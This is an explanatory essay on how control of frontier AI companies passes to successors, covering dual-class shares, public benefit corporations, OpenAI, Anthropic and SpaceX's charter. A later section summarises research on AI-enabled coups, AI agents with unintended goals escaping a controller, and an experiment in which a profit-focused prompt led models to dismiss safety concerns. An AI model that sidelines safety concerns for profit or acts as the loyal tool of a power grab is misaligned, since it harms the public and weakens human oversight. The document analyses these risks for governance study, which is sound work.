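# How Control of a Frontier AI Developer Should Pass to New Leaders

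## What control of a company consists of and how it changes hands

Control of a company is the power to choose the people who run it. When the holder dies, sells or steps aside, that power passes to someone else under share rules, wills, trusts and contracts, often set years earlier. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, have little experience of such transfers because most are young and still led by their founders. But OpenAI's founders had to think about them as early as 2017.

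In 2017, OpenAI's founders were planning a for-profit company alongside their nonprofit, and Elon Musk, a co-founder and the largest donor, wanted control of it. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told a jury in Oakland, California, on May 12, 2026, that his co-founders had asked Musk what would happen to that control when he died. Altman recalled Musk answering, "maybe I should pass it to my children," and said he was not comfortable with that. Fortune (2026) reports slightly different wording, and Altman gave only the gist ("something like") of a conversation almost nine years old.

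This is Altman's account, given as a defendant in Musk's lawsuit. Musk had testified two weeks earlier that any control he gained would have been short-lived. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he said he had sought a majority stake and four of seven board seats, and that both would have shrunk as new investors arrived, much as his majority stake in Tesla had shrunk to about 15%. An email he wrote in September 2017 partly supports this, saying that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly." The email is stronger evidence for him because OpenAI (2024) included it in a selection published to rebut his lawsuit. But OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk had given no assurance of ever giving up his board majority, and Altman testified that Musk refused to put the promise in a contract.

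No court has settled which of them is right. The jury found on May 18 that Musk had sued too late, and it did not rule on the merits, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal.

### Shares, votes, directors and the chief executive

During the 2017 talks, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, exchanged texts about the proposal with Shivon Zilis, who acted as go-between with Musk. The plan seemed to leave all the power with the board, and one of the two asked, "So what power does having a certain % of shares have?" The answer depends on the company's charter, the founding document it files with the state.

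A share entitles its owner to part of whatever the company pays out, and part of the price if someone buys the whole business. Most shares also carry votes. Under the Delaware Code, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, each share has one vote unless the charter provides otherwise. Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect directors. The directors, as a board, manage the company or supervise the people who do, and they owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its shareholders. The board usually picks the chief executive, who runs the business day to day and need not own any shares.

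A charter can also let one class of shares elect its own directors and give some directors more votes than others, under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter. In Musk's 2017 plan, his class of preferred shares would appoint four directors, and the common shareholders would elect three, who in practice would be Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief. Each new lead investor would probably add one more. Musk's four seats would be a majority of the first seven, a third of the twelve-person board he had in mind, and a quarter of a board of sixteen. He called a quarter his minimum comfort level. His equity was negotiated separately. Zilis understood him to want between 50% and 60%, and he also wanted to be chief executive. He could therefore have ended up with more than half of the company's value, a quarter of its board and the chief executive's job, and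 each of those could later have gone to a different person.

A dual-class company has two or more classes of shares with different numbers of votes per share, so someone can hold far more of the votes than of the shares. Suppose a company has 100 shares. Outside investors hold 90 ordinary shares with one vote each, and the founder holds ten super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones, in this case ten each. The founder owns a tenth of the shares but has 100 of the 190 votes.

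| | Shares | Part of the profits | Votes | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 10 | 10% | 100 | 52.6% |
| Outside investors | 90 | 90% | 90 | 47.4% |

If the company pays out $100 million, the founder receives $10 million. The founder also elects every director, because the investors together cannot outvote the founder's ten shares. Under Delaware law, holders of a majority of the votes can remove a director at any time without giving a reason, although a company that staggers its directors' terms normally requires a reason. The founder is therefore the company's controller, meaning the person or body able to elect most directors or decide most shareholder votes.

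The founder could own still less. At ten votes a share, just over one-eleventh of all the shares (about 9.1%) is enough for a majority. Delaware's definition of a controlling stockholder can also cover someone with as little as a third of the votes who manages the company, if the votes and the role together give that person the same power as a majority would. If the founder converted five of the ten super-voting shares into ordinary ones and sold them, the remaining five would carry 50 of 145 votes, or 34%. A founder who was also chief executive might then count as a controlling stockholder with a right to only 5% of the profits.

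### Three kinds of succession

News coverage tends to use "succession" for any change at the top of a company. The word covers three different events, and confusing them makes it hard to tell whether control has changed hands.

The most visible change is the arrival of a new chief executive. In the invented company, the board could dismiss the chief executive and the founder would still have 100 votes. Larry Page handed the top job at Alphabet, Google's parent company, to Sundar Pichai in 2019, while Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin kept most of the votes. At OpenAI, the directors removed Altman in November 2023, and he returned five days later after employees protested. The nonprofit controlled the company throughout, though most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

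A change in who holds the controlling votes attracts less notice, at least at first. Suppose the hypothetical founder dies and leaves the ten shares to a daughter. The directors and chief executive stay in office, because under Delaware law each of them serves until a successor takes over or they resign or are removed. The daughter, an heir in the sense of someone who receives control through family or a will, now has 52.6% of the votes. She might leave everything alone for twenty years or replace the whole board at the first opportunity.

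Musk's co-founders were asking what would happen if he died. Nobody could have inherited his job as chief executive, because a Delaware company fills a vacancy left by death as its bylaws direct or, if they give no direction, by a decision of the board. But whoever inherited the preferred shares would also have inherited the right to appoint four directors, unless the charter ended that right at his death.

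Control can also move without a death or a sale. MPower Financing, a company that lends to international students, was running out of cash in early 2025. Two funds that already held about a quarter of its common stock and $109 million of its debt offered a rescue loan, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). The loan came with an agreement that let the funds name seven directors, a majority of the board, and veto the hiring and firing of managers. The funds also gained an option to convert their existing debt into shares, which would have raised their stake to about 85%, but they had control before they exercised it.

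The third event is a change in the membership of a body that appoints directors. Suppose that the invented founder, while still alive, had put the ten shares into a trust with five trustees. A trust doesn't die, and this one may never sell, but its trustees retire. If the remaining trustees choose each replacement, all five may have been replaced after fifteen years. The trust would still hold the shares, and the chief executive might be the same person, but the founder would have picked none of the people who decide who sits on the board. Musk's plan worked a little like this, since apart from the seats tied to particular shares, nobody could join or leave the board unless all but one of the sitting directors agreed.

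Each of these can happen alone or set off another. An heir who dislikes the company's direction will probably replace the board first, and the new board will then move to replace the chief executive.

### Public benefit corporations

Whoever controls the company, its directors must also follow rules about what they may aim for. In a conventional Delaware company, they may consider employees, customers or the public only insofar as this serves the shareholders' financial interests. A public benefit corporation is also a for-profit company, but Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI's business and Anthropic both take this form, as did the company that Musk had registered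 in September 2017 as the proposed new OpenAI.

This legal duty is hard to enforce. Directors owe no direct duty to the people the purpose is meant to help, and those people cannot sue. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. At the $852 billion valuation that Ortutay reported during the trial, 2% of OpenAI would be worth about $17 billion. Every two years the company must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has served its purpose, but it need not publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require that.

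MPower is a public benefit corporation, and its rescue led to the first written ruling on what directors of such a company owe shareholders when control changes hands. Normally, Delaware directors who sell control must look for the best price reasonably available, a rule lawyers call Revlon after the case that established it. Some of MPower's other shareholders sued, arguing that the committee of directors that approved the deal had not searched hard enough for a better one. The funds' option let them convert debt into stock at $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round in 2021. On July 29, 2026, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case. He held that directors who must balance three interests cannot also be required to maximize one of them.

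The ruling is limited. The plaintiffs conceded that the committee was independent and never alleged that it had ignored the public purpose, so the court did not have to examine the quality of the balancing. It also left open whether some modified form of close review might apply in another case. Directors gain discretion to refuse the highest bidder for the sake of the public purpose, but the same discretion protected a board that handed control to the company's lenders.

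The public benefit corporation form also does not affect who picks the directors. A controller who does not care about the company's public purpose can elect directors who give it little weight, and the law protects those directors as long as their decisions are informed, disinterested and not so bad that no sensible person would approve them. The controller may also be able to drop the purpose altogether. Until 2020, a Delaware company needed a supermajority of its shareholders to give up public benefit status, but the legislature removed that requirement, and an ordinary majority is now enough unless the charter sets a higher bar.

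### Harm to people who hold no shares

At most companies, the people harmed by a bad controller have some protection. Shareholders can sell their shares, employees can resign, and lenders write conditions into their loans. Company law focuses on conflicts among these groups, especially on stopping a controller from enriching themselves at the other shareholders' expense.

Suppose that the invented company can earn an extra $100 million by releasing a product before it finishes testing it, and that the release will do $500 million of damage to strangers who can't prove where the damage came from. The founder gains $10 million and the outside investors gain $90 million. Both would vote for the release, so taking away the founder's extra votes would make no difference. In real life, lawsuits and insurance push some of the cost back onto the company, but shareholders can lose no more than they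 invested, so a company worth $1 billion cannot pay for $20 billion of harm.

Factories that pollute rivers pose the same problem. The case for treating a frontier developer differently rests on how large the harm to outsiders could be, for instance if criminals use a model to attack power grids or if a system escapes its operators' control. People disagree about how likely that is. OpenAI's founders took the risk seriously from the start. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity." Asked in court whether running an AI company for profit is a safety risk, Musk said that it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that this applied to his own company, xAI, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

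If the board decides what is safe to release, then whoever chooses the board has power over people who will never own a share. Sutskever and Brockman came close to saying so in the email that ended the 2017 talks. Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), the company would matter far more than any individual who left. Employees did have leverage at OpenAI in 2023, when their protests brought Altman back, but the public has no comparable way to leave.

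As of December 2026, the leading developers can be roughly grouped by who controls them. Super-voting shares give founders control of Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Alphabet (Larry Page and Sergey Brin together) and SpaceX (Elon Musk), which now owns xAI. DeepSeek, a privately held Chinese developer, is also controlled by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. At OpenAI a nonprofit appoints the board, while Anthropic combines a founders' share with a trust. Microsoft and Amazon, which train their own large models, have no controller in this sense because no single shareholder has close to a majority of the votes.

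## The arguments for continuity and for accountability

A frontier AI developer's mistakes can hurt people who own none of it. Two arguments start from this fact but lead to opposite conclusions about whether a founder's control, which the other shareholders cannot remove, should pass to a successor. The argument in favour is mission continuity, which means that the company's stated purpose survives after the people who set it have left. The argument against is entrenchment, which means that a controller is protected from removal however bad their decisions are.

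### The case for continuity

The case rests on five premises:

1. Safety will sometimes cost the company money.
2. Dispersed shareholders, who each own a tiny part of the company, will resist paying.
3. The founders are willing to pay.
4. Protected control lets them act on that willingness.
5. A successor whom they choose will inherit it.

If all five hold, founders should be able to hand on their protected votes.

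Safety costs money, because testing delays releases and human supervision slows research that AI agents could otherwise do without stopping. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that sessions of its Claude model spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Not all of that waiting serves safety, but as agents take over the rest of the work, each remaining human check delays a larger share of the total. Companies then have a growing reason to drop the checks, especially if their rivals already have.

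Many shareholders care about other people, so it is less obvious why they would resist paying for safety. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies an explanation by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales to OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by cutting safety tests. One shareholder would make $1,000 by accepting, but would give up $5,000 to stop the plan if the choice were hers alone. She puts the chance that her few shares decide the outcome at one in a thousand, so she weighs only about $5 of harm against her $1,000 gain, and sells. Thousands of others who would have preferred the bid to fail do the same. Directors who expect this cut the tests themselves, to keep the share price high enough to deter a bidder. Hart and Zingales call the result amoral drift, and dual-class shares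 are one of their remedies.

At the AI companies, though, much of the pressure has come from what the Harvard chapter calls "superstakeholders," meaning employees and suppliers whom the company pays partly in shares and cannot easily replace. A sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, so the staff had a great deal to lose from anything that slowed the company down. Extra votes protect a founder from shareholders but not from engineers who threaten to join a rival. The chapter describes companies that were still private, and Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public, so dispersed shareholders will matter more. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that some investors might discount the stock because the company is a public benefit corporation.

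Whether the founders will make sacrifices for safety depends on the particular people, and the evidence is mixed. In February 2026, Anthropic resisted demands from the US Department of Defense, at serious risk to its business, while OpenAI did not visibly resist. Andrew Muchin Goldblatt, a legal scholar at UCLA, treats the episode as a test of governance in a paper whose abstract LexBlog published. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic is playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads the filing as saying that the company will not slow its development alone, so founders may accept losing a contract but not falling behind competitors.

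In the law article *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, Goshen and Hamdani (2016) defend protecting founders from investors. They start from a founder who believes that a strategy will earn more than the market does, a belief they call idiosyncratic vision. Investors can't observe everything the founder knows. When a project runs late, they can't tell whether the founder is lazy, incompetent or unlucky, and even with the same facts they may disagree with the founder. So investors want the right to stop the project midway, and the founder wants control to prevent that.

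Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford. Investors controlled his first car company and shut it down after he kept perfecting the design when they wanted cars to sell. At his second company they replaced him with Henry Leland, and he insisted on controlling his third, the Ford Motor Company. Goshen and Hamdani don't claim that founders are always right. The investors renamed the second company Cadillac and did well with the car Ford had designed.

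The mechanism probably carries over to safety, because investors can't easily verify that a model is too dangerous to release and may suspect that a founder who says so is vain or making excuses. But the bargain that makes it fair does not. In Goshen and Hamdani's account, investors accept a founder's control because they share in the profits in proportion to their holdings if the founder turns out to be right. When a founder holds back a dangerous model, most of the benefit goes to people who haven't invested in the company. The founder may also never find out who was right, whereas Ford could tell from his car sales.

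Founder control has not kept commercial pressure out, either. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that business incentives increasingly shape research priorities at the leading AI companies, and that only 4% of the corporate papers it reviewed dealt with high-stakes uses such as medicine, finance or persuasion. It covers Google DeepMind, whose parent company has remained under its founders' control. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what a company does internally, but these findings weaken the claim that protected votes are enough.

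### Whether a successor inherits the will

The continuity case is weakest at the last step, because a will can transfer votes but not a founder's personal willingness to lose money for other people's safety. Goshen and Hamdani trace a founder's vision to experience, talent, knowledge, character and intuition, none of which a trust deed can transfer. The founder's standing doesn't transfer automatically either. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) argues that the power of celebrated chief executives over their boards does not come from their formal influence over who becomes a director. A successor may therefore have all of the founder's votes but be much less able to persuade staff, lenders and customers to accept a costly delay.

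Goldblatt concludes that "leadership conviction, not corporate form" separated Anthropic from OpenAI in the Pentagon dispute. The dispute was one episode, and the two companies also differed in other ways. If he is right, his finding supports protecting the founders who showed that conviction, because successors who hold the same shares may not have it.

Founders can try to choose a successor for conviction, and they may have worked with a candidate for a decade and seen that person turn down money. A co-founder who has done this is a safer choice than a son or daughter who has never had to. But anyone who wants the position has a reason to sound committed, and the founder cannot observe how a candidate will behave once the founder is gone and billions of dollars are at stake. Investors face the same problem when they back a founder, so they ask for the right to step in later, which a dead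 founder cannot do.

The doubt also grows with each handover. Suppose each one has an 80% chance of producing a controller as willing to make sacrifices as the last, and that this willingness never returns once lost. The chance that it survives three handovers is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Even at 95% per handover, it is only about 86%. Nobody knows the true figures. A body with several members might do better than one heir because it can replace a bad choice, but it can also drift as a group. Mowshowitz expects the trust that will take over Anthropic, once enough founders have left, to be "a good governance body, not an AI safety body."

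### The case for accountability

The opposing case has four premises:

1. Any controller's fitness and values can change.
2. Inheritance does not select for fitness.
3. Locked control removes the means of correction.
4. People outside the company bear much of the cost of the errors.

It follows that somebody other than the controller should be able to end the control.

*The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) uses the media company Viacom to illustrate how a controller's fitness can decline. Sumner Redstone was one of the most successful people in Hollywood when Viacom adopted dual-class shares in 1990. By 2016 he was 93, and a lawsuit by the company's former chief executive and a longtime director alleged that he could no longer read, write or speak coherently. The parties settled before any court ruled on his competence. Public investors owned about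 90% of the equity but had no say in who controlled the company.

Bebchuk and Kastiel accept that a founder may be the best leader in the early years, but argue that this advantage fades while the drawbacks of protecting the founder's control grow. The founders of Snap, the maker of Snapchat, were 26 and 28 when it went public with lifetime control in place, so the structure could easily last fifty years. In *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, they ask whether investors can be sure that Musk, then 54, will still be a fitting leader at 74 or 84.

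Old age is the plainest way a controller can change, but a controller can also stay sharp and come to want something else. *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) warns of founders who pursue a costly vision that increases their personal impact and exposes the company to excessive risk. At a frontier developer, that vision could be reaching superintelligence first, which the founder might sincerely describe as the safe choice. Values can also improve, and a careless founder may become careful after an accident. The case for accountability requires only that outsiders cannot predict which way a founder's values will change.

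The premise about inheritance is strong for children but weaker for successors whom the founder picked from a wide field, because family succession draws on a handful of people, whatever their abilities. Studies of heirs can test how much this matters for profits, but they provide little evidence about care for the public. Putting the shares in trust does not solve the problem by itself. Most of the trustees due to take over Redstone's stake had no proven experience of leading a large public company, and SpaceX's prospectus does not name the heirs or trustees who would presumably take over from Musk.

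A controller can benefit from staying on even when stepping aside would make the company more valuable. Suppose the invented founder, who has 10% of the profits, could raise the company's value by $200 million by giving up the extra votes and letting the investors hire a better chief executive. The founder would gain $20 million. If being in control is worth $30 million to the founder, in salary, status, influence and favourable deals, the founder will keep it and the investors will miss out on $180 million. Economists call these rewards private benefits of control. Bebchuk and Kastiel use this reasoning to explain why controllers hold on for too long, and the problem gets worse as the founder's stake shrinks.

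But a founder who keeps control to protect the public would look the same. Preventing harm to strangers is worth something to that founder and nothing to the investors as investors, so it counts as a benefit to the founder alone, like the salary and the status. For anyone who thinks the founder's caution is justified, the $180 million may be a fair price. Evidence that investors value dual-class companies less over time therefore can't settle the question for a frontier developer, because it measures only investors' losses.

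### Whether shareholders would do better

Defenders of founder control have a good reply, which is that shareholders do not guard the public's interests either. In the earlier example of a hasty release, the investors gained more than the founder did. Shareholders with the power to dismiss a controller would remove one who let thieves steal a model or wrecked the company's reputation with customers, because those errors cost them money, but they would readily keep one who earned high profits by pushing risk onto strangers.

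In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) agree that society may gain from guardians inside AI companies, but doubt that self-appointed ones are the answer. They argue that such guardians answer to nobody, and that no pay scheme can reward them for benefiting society well because the goal is too open-ended. Critics usually complain that guardians give in to investors. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may also do too much, hurting investors and setting back their own cause. They say this happened at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's and at OpenAI in 2023. Two cases are weak support for a general rule, and Ben & Jerry's independent directors had worked with its owner for two decades before the arrangement collapsed. Fried and Reiter also say that guardians at one or two companies will do little good if unguarded rivals rush to take the business those companies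 give up.

That last point weakens both arguments, because if rivals will release whatever a careful company holds back, neither a loyal successor nor alert shareholders can protect the public much. *Amoral Drift* concludes that citizens who believe the threat is serious should not leave it to private arrangements. Fan and Nguyen, in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, propose changing company law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup. A rule that binds every company puts careful ones at less of a disadvantage, though the controller would still choose the committee's directors unless the law said otherwise.

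### When a controller no longer needs the staff

Whoever a controller puts in charge still needs staff to carry out orders, and staff can refuse, resign or go to the press. This has limited control at AI companies, including that of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, although in that case the staff used their power against the people charged with the safety mission.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this limit. They focus mainly on the seizure of a state, for which a would-be dictator has always needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom might refuse. If AI systems loyal to one person could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group could seize power without that cooperation. Inside a company, the same change would let a controller run research, security and product releases with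 a handful of trusted people.

The companies have moved some of their work to AI. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its own systems as of November 2026, and the share of the company's AI research led by AI agents rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50. People still set the overall direction and decide whether to train or release a model. But chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees make the training and release decisions, and a controller can replace all of them through the board. AI is taking over the work of the staff whom a controller would find harder to replace.

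This matters most for a successor whom staff distrust. Today a founder must consider whether the researchers will work for the chosen person, because if they leave, the company loses much of its value to a rival. That gives staff an informal veto over a bad choice. With enough AI labour, the founder can ignore the veto. An heir with no standing in the field could dismiss everyone who objected and carry on, and outsiders might notice little beyond some departures.

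AI agents might object in the staff's place, since developers train models to refuse some requests, but the controller also decides how to train them. Changes much smaller than retraining can also shift their behaviour. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) tested how language models in corporate roles judged documents that raised safety concerns. A single sentence naming profitability as the main objective made the models more likely to dismiss the concerns, and so did mild wording such as "sound business judgment." The experiment used one document at a time in a simplified setting, and the effect appeared only in borderline cases, but those are the cases in which a worried engineer might have raised the concern with someone.

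A successor who ran the company through AI agents would also risk losing control of it. In the online discussion of the coup report, one commenter pointed out that people who use AI to seize power must trust it to act for them and can't easily have other people check it. An heir who had driven out the staff would be in the same position. If the agents had goals that nobody intended, the heir could hold a majority of the votes and still not control anything important.

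AI labour would also give careful successors some freedom. If employees with valuable shares are pushing for faster releases, a controller who depends on them less can more easily refuse. Because AI labour makes the controller's character matter more, for good and ill, getting the succession wrong would do more harm.

### Three thought experiments

Suppose the founder's daughter inherits the ten super-voting shares in the invented company. She is not malicious, but security bores her and she cuts its budget. Thieves steal the company's most capable model. The company loses $500 million in value, and criminals who use the model do $2 billion of damage to people outside the company. She bears $50 million of the company's loss and the investors bear $450 million. The investors want to remove her, but they have 90 votes to her 100. If each share had one vote, they would have 90 of the 100 votes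 and could elect a new board.

Here the accountability argument looks right, and shareholders and the public want the same thing. But the investors would vote after the theft, so their power would prevent a second disaster, not the first, unless fear of dismissal had made her more careful. When a harm cannot be undone, choosing the successor well matters more than being able to remove them. A defender of continuity could say that the founder chose badly, but if one bad choice can last forty years, the company depends on the founder never making one.

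Suppose instead that the founder's extra votes ended at death. The directors appoint a careful chief executive, who finds that a new model may help criminals attack hospitals and postpones its release, at a cost of $1 billion in profit. She estimates a 10% chance that an immediate release would do $20 billion of harm, which the delay would prevent. The shareholders elect a new board, which dismisses her and releases the model. The shareholders gain $1 billion, at an expected cost of $2 billion to other people. Public benefit status would have allowed the old directors to support her, but it could not have kept them in office.

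The calculation changes if a rival is about to release a similar model. If there is an 80% chance that the rival's model will cause the same harm anyway, the delay prevents only a fifth of the expected damage, or $400 million, and still costs $1 billion. The shareholders may then reach the better result, even if they are selfish. Her estimate of 10% might also be wrong, and someone needs to be able to tell a careful chief executive from a timid one. Shareholders have the wrong incentives for that job, and an heir or a self-appointed trustee may have no particular skill at it.

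In the last case, control is continuous but the company abandons its mission. The founder set up the company to develop AI safely and kept a majority of the votes to protect that purpose from investors. Ten years later, the founder decides that winning the race is what matters, closes the safety team and replaces the directors who protest. The founder can now use the votes meant to protect the original mission to overrule anyone who still supports it.

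The founder might reply that the company has adapted its purpose, not abandoned it, and sometimes that will be true. OpenAI's founders came to believe that they could not compete on donations and added a for-profit company, and people still disagree about whether that served or betrayed the mission. But in the invented company, only the founder judges whether a change serves the purpose. Even if it is a public benefit corporation, only large investors could sue over the purpose, and they profit from the new direction.

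## What happens to super-voting shares when the holder dies, declines or sells

A founder's extra votes last only as long as the charter allows. The invented company's charter might convert the founder's ten super-voting shares into ordinary ones when the founder dies, or it might let the founder's descendants vote them for a century. Founders and their lawyers usually settle these terms before the company sells shares to the public, and outside investors who dislike them can do little except refuse to buy.

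### Charter rules on sale, death and incapacity

A super-voting share normally converts into an ordinary one when its holder transfers it. If the founder in the example sells all ten shares to an outsider, the buyer gets ten ordinary shares with 10 of the company's 100 votes, and the company no longer has a controller. This stops founders from selling control to an outsider. It also gives them a reason to keep their shares, since no buyer will pay for votes that disappear in the sale.

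Most charters make exceptions so that founders can plan for taxes and inheritance. A narrow exception lets the founder move shares into a trust or private company only while the founder keeps the power to vote them, so the extra votes cannot outlast the founder's control. A broad exception lets relatives or their trustees receive and vote the shares, so control can pass down a family.

If the charter converts super-voting shares when the holder dies, the heirs inherit ordinary shares. Otherwise death is treated like any other transfer, and the shares keep their extra votes if the new holder is on the list of permitted recipients. Under both Delaware and Texas law, the executor votes the shares while settling the estate, which can take years if the estate is large. Many founders avoid the delay by putting their shares into a revocable trust, which they can change or cancel while alive and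 usually run as trustee. When such a founder dies, the successor trustee named in the trust deed can vote the shares almost at once.

Incapacity is harder because it may have no clear starting date. Several technology companies' charters leave it to a doctor to determine incapacity, and the doctor must expect the condition to be fatal or to last at least a year. If anyone disputes the finding, the founder keeps the votes until a court has ruled and no appeal remains. Without such a clause, the decision falls to the people named in the trust deed, often one or two doctors, or to a judge who can appoint a guardian. Directors have no general power to declare a shareholder unfit to vote.

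### How little a controller needs to own

Founders can also sell most of their shares without losing control. Let *s* be the controller's fraction of all the shares, with ten votes each, and suppose that everyone else holds one-vote shares. For a majority, the controller needs

10*s* > 1 − *s*, which means 11*s* > 1, or *s* > 1/11.

One-eleventh is about 9.1%. *SpaceX said to weigh dual-class IPO shares to empower Musk* (Gould and Ludlow, 2026) reports that some founders get 20 votes a share, which lowers the threshold to 1/21, or about 4.8%.

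Bebchuk and Kastiel, in *Top IPO, Weak Governance*, call a person in this position a small-minority controller. In their model, a decision gives the controller a private benefit *B* and costs the company *L*. A controller who owns a fraction α of the shares bears only α*L*, and so gains whenever *L* is less than *B*/α. If the private benefit is $100 million, a controller who owns half the company would accept a company loss of up to $200 million, while one who owns 9.1% would accept a loss of up to about $1.1 billion.

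A controller can keep control with a stake even smaller than 9.1%. Bebchuk and Kastiel point out that the controller can have the company give every shareholder two new nonvoting shares per existing share. This doesn't change anyone's portion of the profits or votes, but the controller can then sell all the nonvoting shares, two-thirds of the stake, and keep every vote. A 9.1% stake would fall to about 3%.

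### SpaceX

SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and went public on June 12. Its Class A shares, which the public can buy, have one vote each, and its Class B shares have ten. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus filed nine days before the listing, includes an ownership table that lists Musk with 85.1% of the votes before the share sale and 84.4% after it, counting 350 million Class B shares he could get by exercising options. The cover page lists 82.4%, which leaves out the options and uses a slightly different share count. The Standard's *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026), a Reuters report, states that he held 48.4% of the shares on June 30 and has had more than 82% of the votes since the listing.

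Musk also has protection that doesn't depend on his overall majority. Under SpaceX's *Restated Certificate of Formation*, the charter that took effect at the listing, Class B holders vote separately to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which means five on a board of eight. They keep this right as long as any Class B share exists. Bebchuk and Kastiel calculated their 9.1% threshold from press reports before the prospectus came out, and this clause makes the true threshold lower. The prospectus lists about 384 million Class B shares held by other people. If they kept them all, Musk could outvote them within the class with slightly more than that number, about 2.9% of all SpaceX shares. He would then have roughly 19% of the total votes and still choose most of the board. If the others sold theirs, he would need only one Class B share.

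The charter also makes Musk chairman and chief executive for as long as he is willing. Removing him from either job, or from the board, takes a majority of the Class B votes, of which he holds about 93%, in addition to any approval the directors must give. Bebchuk told Reuters that such a provision is "not common," because boards can usually dismiss a chief executive and controllers rely on their power to replace the board (Miami Herald, *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*). The difference would matter most if Musk became ill. At an ordinary founder-controlled company, directors could replace an ailing founder as chief executive, at the risk of losing their seats. SpaceX's directors cannot do this on their own, even if they accept that risk.

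Musk defended the arrangement in a post quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Explains Why the SpaceX Board Must Be Powerless*, saying he needed to make sure SpaceX "stays focused on making life multiplanetary." Supporters add that a board able to dismiss him after one bad year could wreck projects that take decades. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, gives Warren Buffett and Alphabet's founders as examples of people who used similar power to fund long bets that paid off, but says that in many other cases failure became entrenched. SpaceX told investors that it is "highly dependent" on Musk, that his death or disability could seriously disrupt it, and that it carries no insurance on his life.

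These are arguments for protecting Musk, and they give little reason to protect whoever comes after him. The charter states the company's purpose as any lawful business, so an heir with Musk's votes would have no legal duty to care about Mars or safe AI. At Tesla, which has one class of shares, Musk asked for enough votes to sway decisions but still wanted it to be possible to dismiss him if he lost his mind, as KTVU's *Musk pleads with Tesla investors to approve his massive $1T pay package* reports. He has more voting power at SpaceX than he sought at Tesla.

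The charter has no clause on a holder's death or incapacity, so the outcome depends on who receives the shares. The permitted recipients include a holder's spouse, former spouses, parents, grandparents, descendants, siblings, and the siblings' descendants. The exception isn't limited to gifts, so a holder could sell super-voting shares directly to a brother, but could sell them to a cousin's child only by first passing them through a closer relative. Anyone who receives shares under these rules also becomes a qualified holder, whose own relatives can then receive them. Musk could leave shares to a daughter, she could pass them to her husband, and he could pass them to a brother who had never met Musk, with the shares keeping ten votes each throughout.

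The rules also allow for successors outside the family. A trust can hold Class B shares if its trustees are relatives, professional trustees or people appointed by either. The original holder can define the trust's purpose, so Musk could create a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. A tax-exempt nonprofit can hold the shares if family members or other qualified holders elect most of its board. The directors, most of whom Musk elects through his shares, can approve any other transfer made solely for estate or succession planning. Musk could therefore leave control to a colleague, a foundation or a child, and could change his choice as often as he likes.

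Most of Musk's votes are already in trusts. SpaceX's prospectus lists four, and he is the trustee of each. The largest, a revocable trust created in 2003, holds about two-thirds of the Class B shares. If he died, its next trustee could elect a majority of the directors alone, provided that person met the charter's rules. Musk holds another 1.3 billion Class B shares in his own name, subject to performance conditions, and those would presumably go through his estate. An executor who is not a relative does not clearly fit any of the charter's categories, so lawyers could argue about whether those shares convert on the way to his heirs, but the revocable trust has enough votes to control the board either way.

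Bebchuk and Kastiel say the risk is hard to assess because the prospectus does not identify who would take over. The next trustee's name, and the test for replacing Musk if he becomes incapable, are presumably in the 2003 trust deed or its amendments, which are private. If Musk became incapacitated, the directors could not dismiss him without the Class B votes, most of which he would be casting as trustee. Only someone acting under the deed, or a court, could replace him as trustee.

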